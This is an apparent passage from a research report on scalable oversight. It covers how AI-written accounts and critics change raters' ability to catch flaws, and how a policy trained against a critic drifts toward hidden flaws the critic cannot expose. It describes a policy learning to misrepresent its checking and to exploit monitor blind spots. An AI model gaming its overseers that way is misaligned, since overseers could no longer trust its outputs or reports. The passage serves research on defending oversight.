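Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the overseers' criterion but did not change their sensitivity. The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weak. The review that exposed each error was always on screen, and overseers caught nearly every error under every condition. If the long accounts had made correct recommendations look worse and flawed ones no different, true sensitivity would have fallen, but the rates would have looked the same. The experiment also had no human participants, and people might react to such accounts in the opposite way.

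A policy trained against the susceptible overseers would probably learn not to describe any checking, because these overseers were more likely to approve recommendations without such a description. It could learn this whether or not it had checked anything.

Asking the same AI judge repeatedly adds little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of pooling human raters. One of the most consistent judges gave different verdicts across its three runs in only about 1% of cases. Its mistakes on a given item are almost perfectly correlated, so a hundred runs would be barely more accurate than one. Combining different models, or a model and a person, could improve accuracy more.

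### When the policy trains against the aid

When an aid helps set the reward, training optimizes the policy against that aid too. The earlier example of hidden flaws shows how much of the benefit can survive this. Before training, a fifth of the outputs had a flaw that no rater could see. After training, 74% of outputs were sound and nearly all the rest had hidden flaws.

Now suppose a critic exposes three quarters of the hidden flaws, with no false complaints. The calculation is otherwise the same.

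| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| d′ before training | 1.28 | 2.12 |
| Sound outputs after training | 74% | 91% |
| d′ after training | 0.12 | 0.55 |

About half of the gain in raters' d′ from the critic disappears after training, because the policy now rarely produces the flaws that the critic can expose. The policy's improvement remains. Assisted raters' d′ can therefore fall even when the aid has worked, and a high d′ before training does not guarantee that raters will detect flaws as well afterwards.

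The outcome is worse if the remaining hidden flaws earn extra reward. If they earn one extra point and λ is 0.5, as in the earlier example, 61% of outputs are sound with the critic, compared with 29% without it. More pressure would keep shifting the policy towards the flaws the critic can't detect.

Collecting new labels between rounds of training helps little if the raters keep making the same mistake. In the first version of the example, a second round of equal strength with the same raters and critic raises the share of sound outputs from 91% to 92%. If the developer first improves the critic so that it exposes half of the remaining hidden flaws, the second round raises it to 96%.

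Someone therefore has to find the new flaws before the labelling starts. Specialists could spend hours checking a small sample of the current policy's outputs, running the code or tracing every citation, and turn the flaws they find into training examples for the raters and the critic. The developer can repeat this each round, as long as the specialists find flaws faster than optimization brings out new ones. Keeping ahead is harder when a flaw is too subtle even for the specialists, or when checking one output takes a week.

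Developers could train the critic alongside the policy so that the policy isn't optimized against a fixed critic. But if the critic's reward depends on persuading raters, it has the same incentive as the policy to make false but convincing claims. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the critic for finding planted flaws and penalizing it for complaining about outputs known to be sound, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone has thought to plant.

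A developer can also leave one checking method out of the reward and use it only to measure the policy. Using that check to choose the best of ten checkpoints still favors policies that exploit its errors somewhat, but far less than training against it for thousands of steps. The most reliable check would usually also improve the labels most, but once the developer uses it for training, it no longer measures the result independently.
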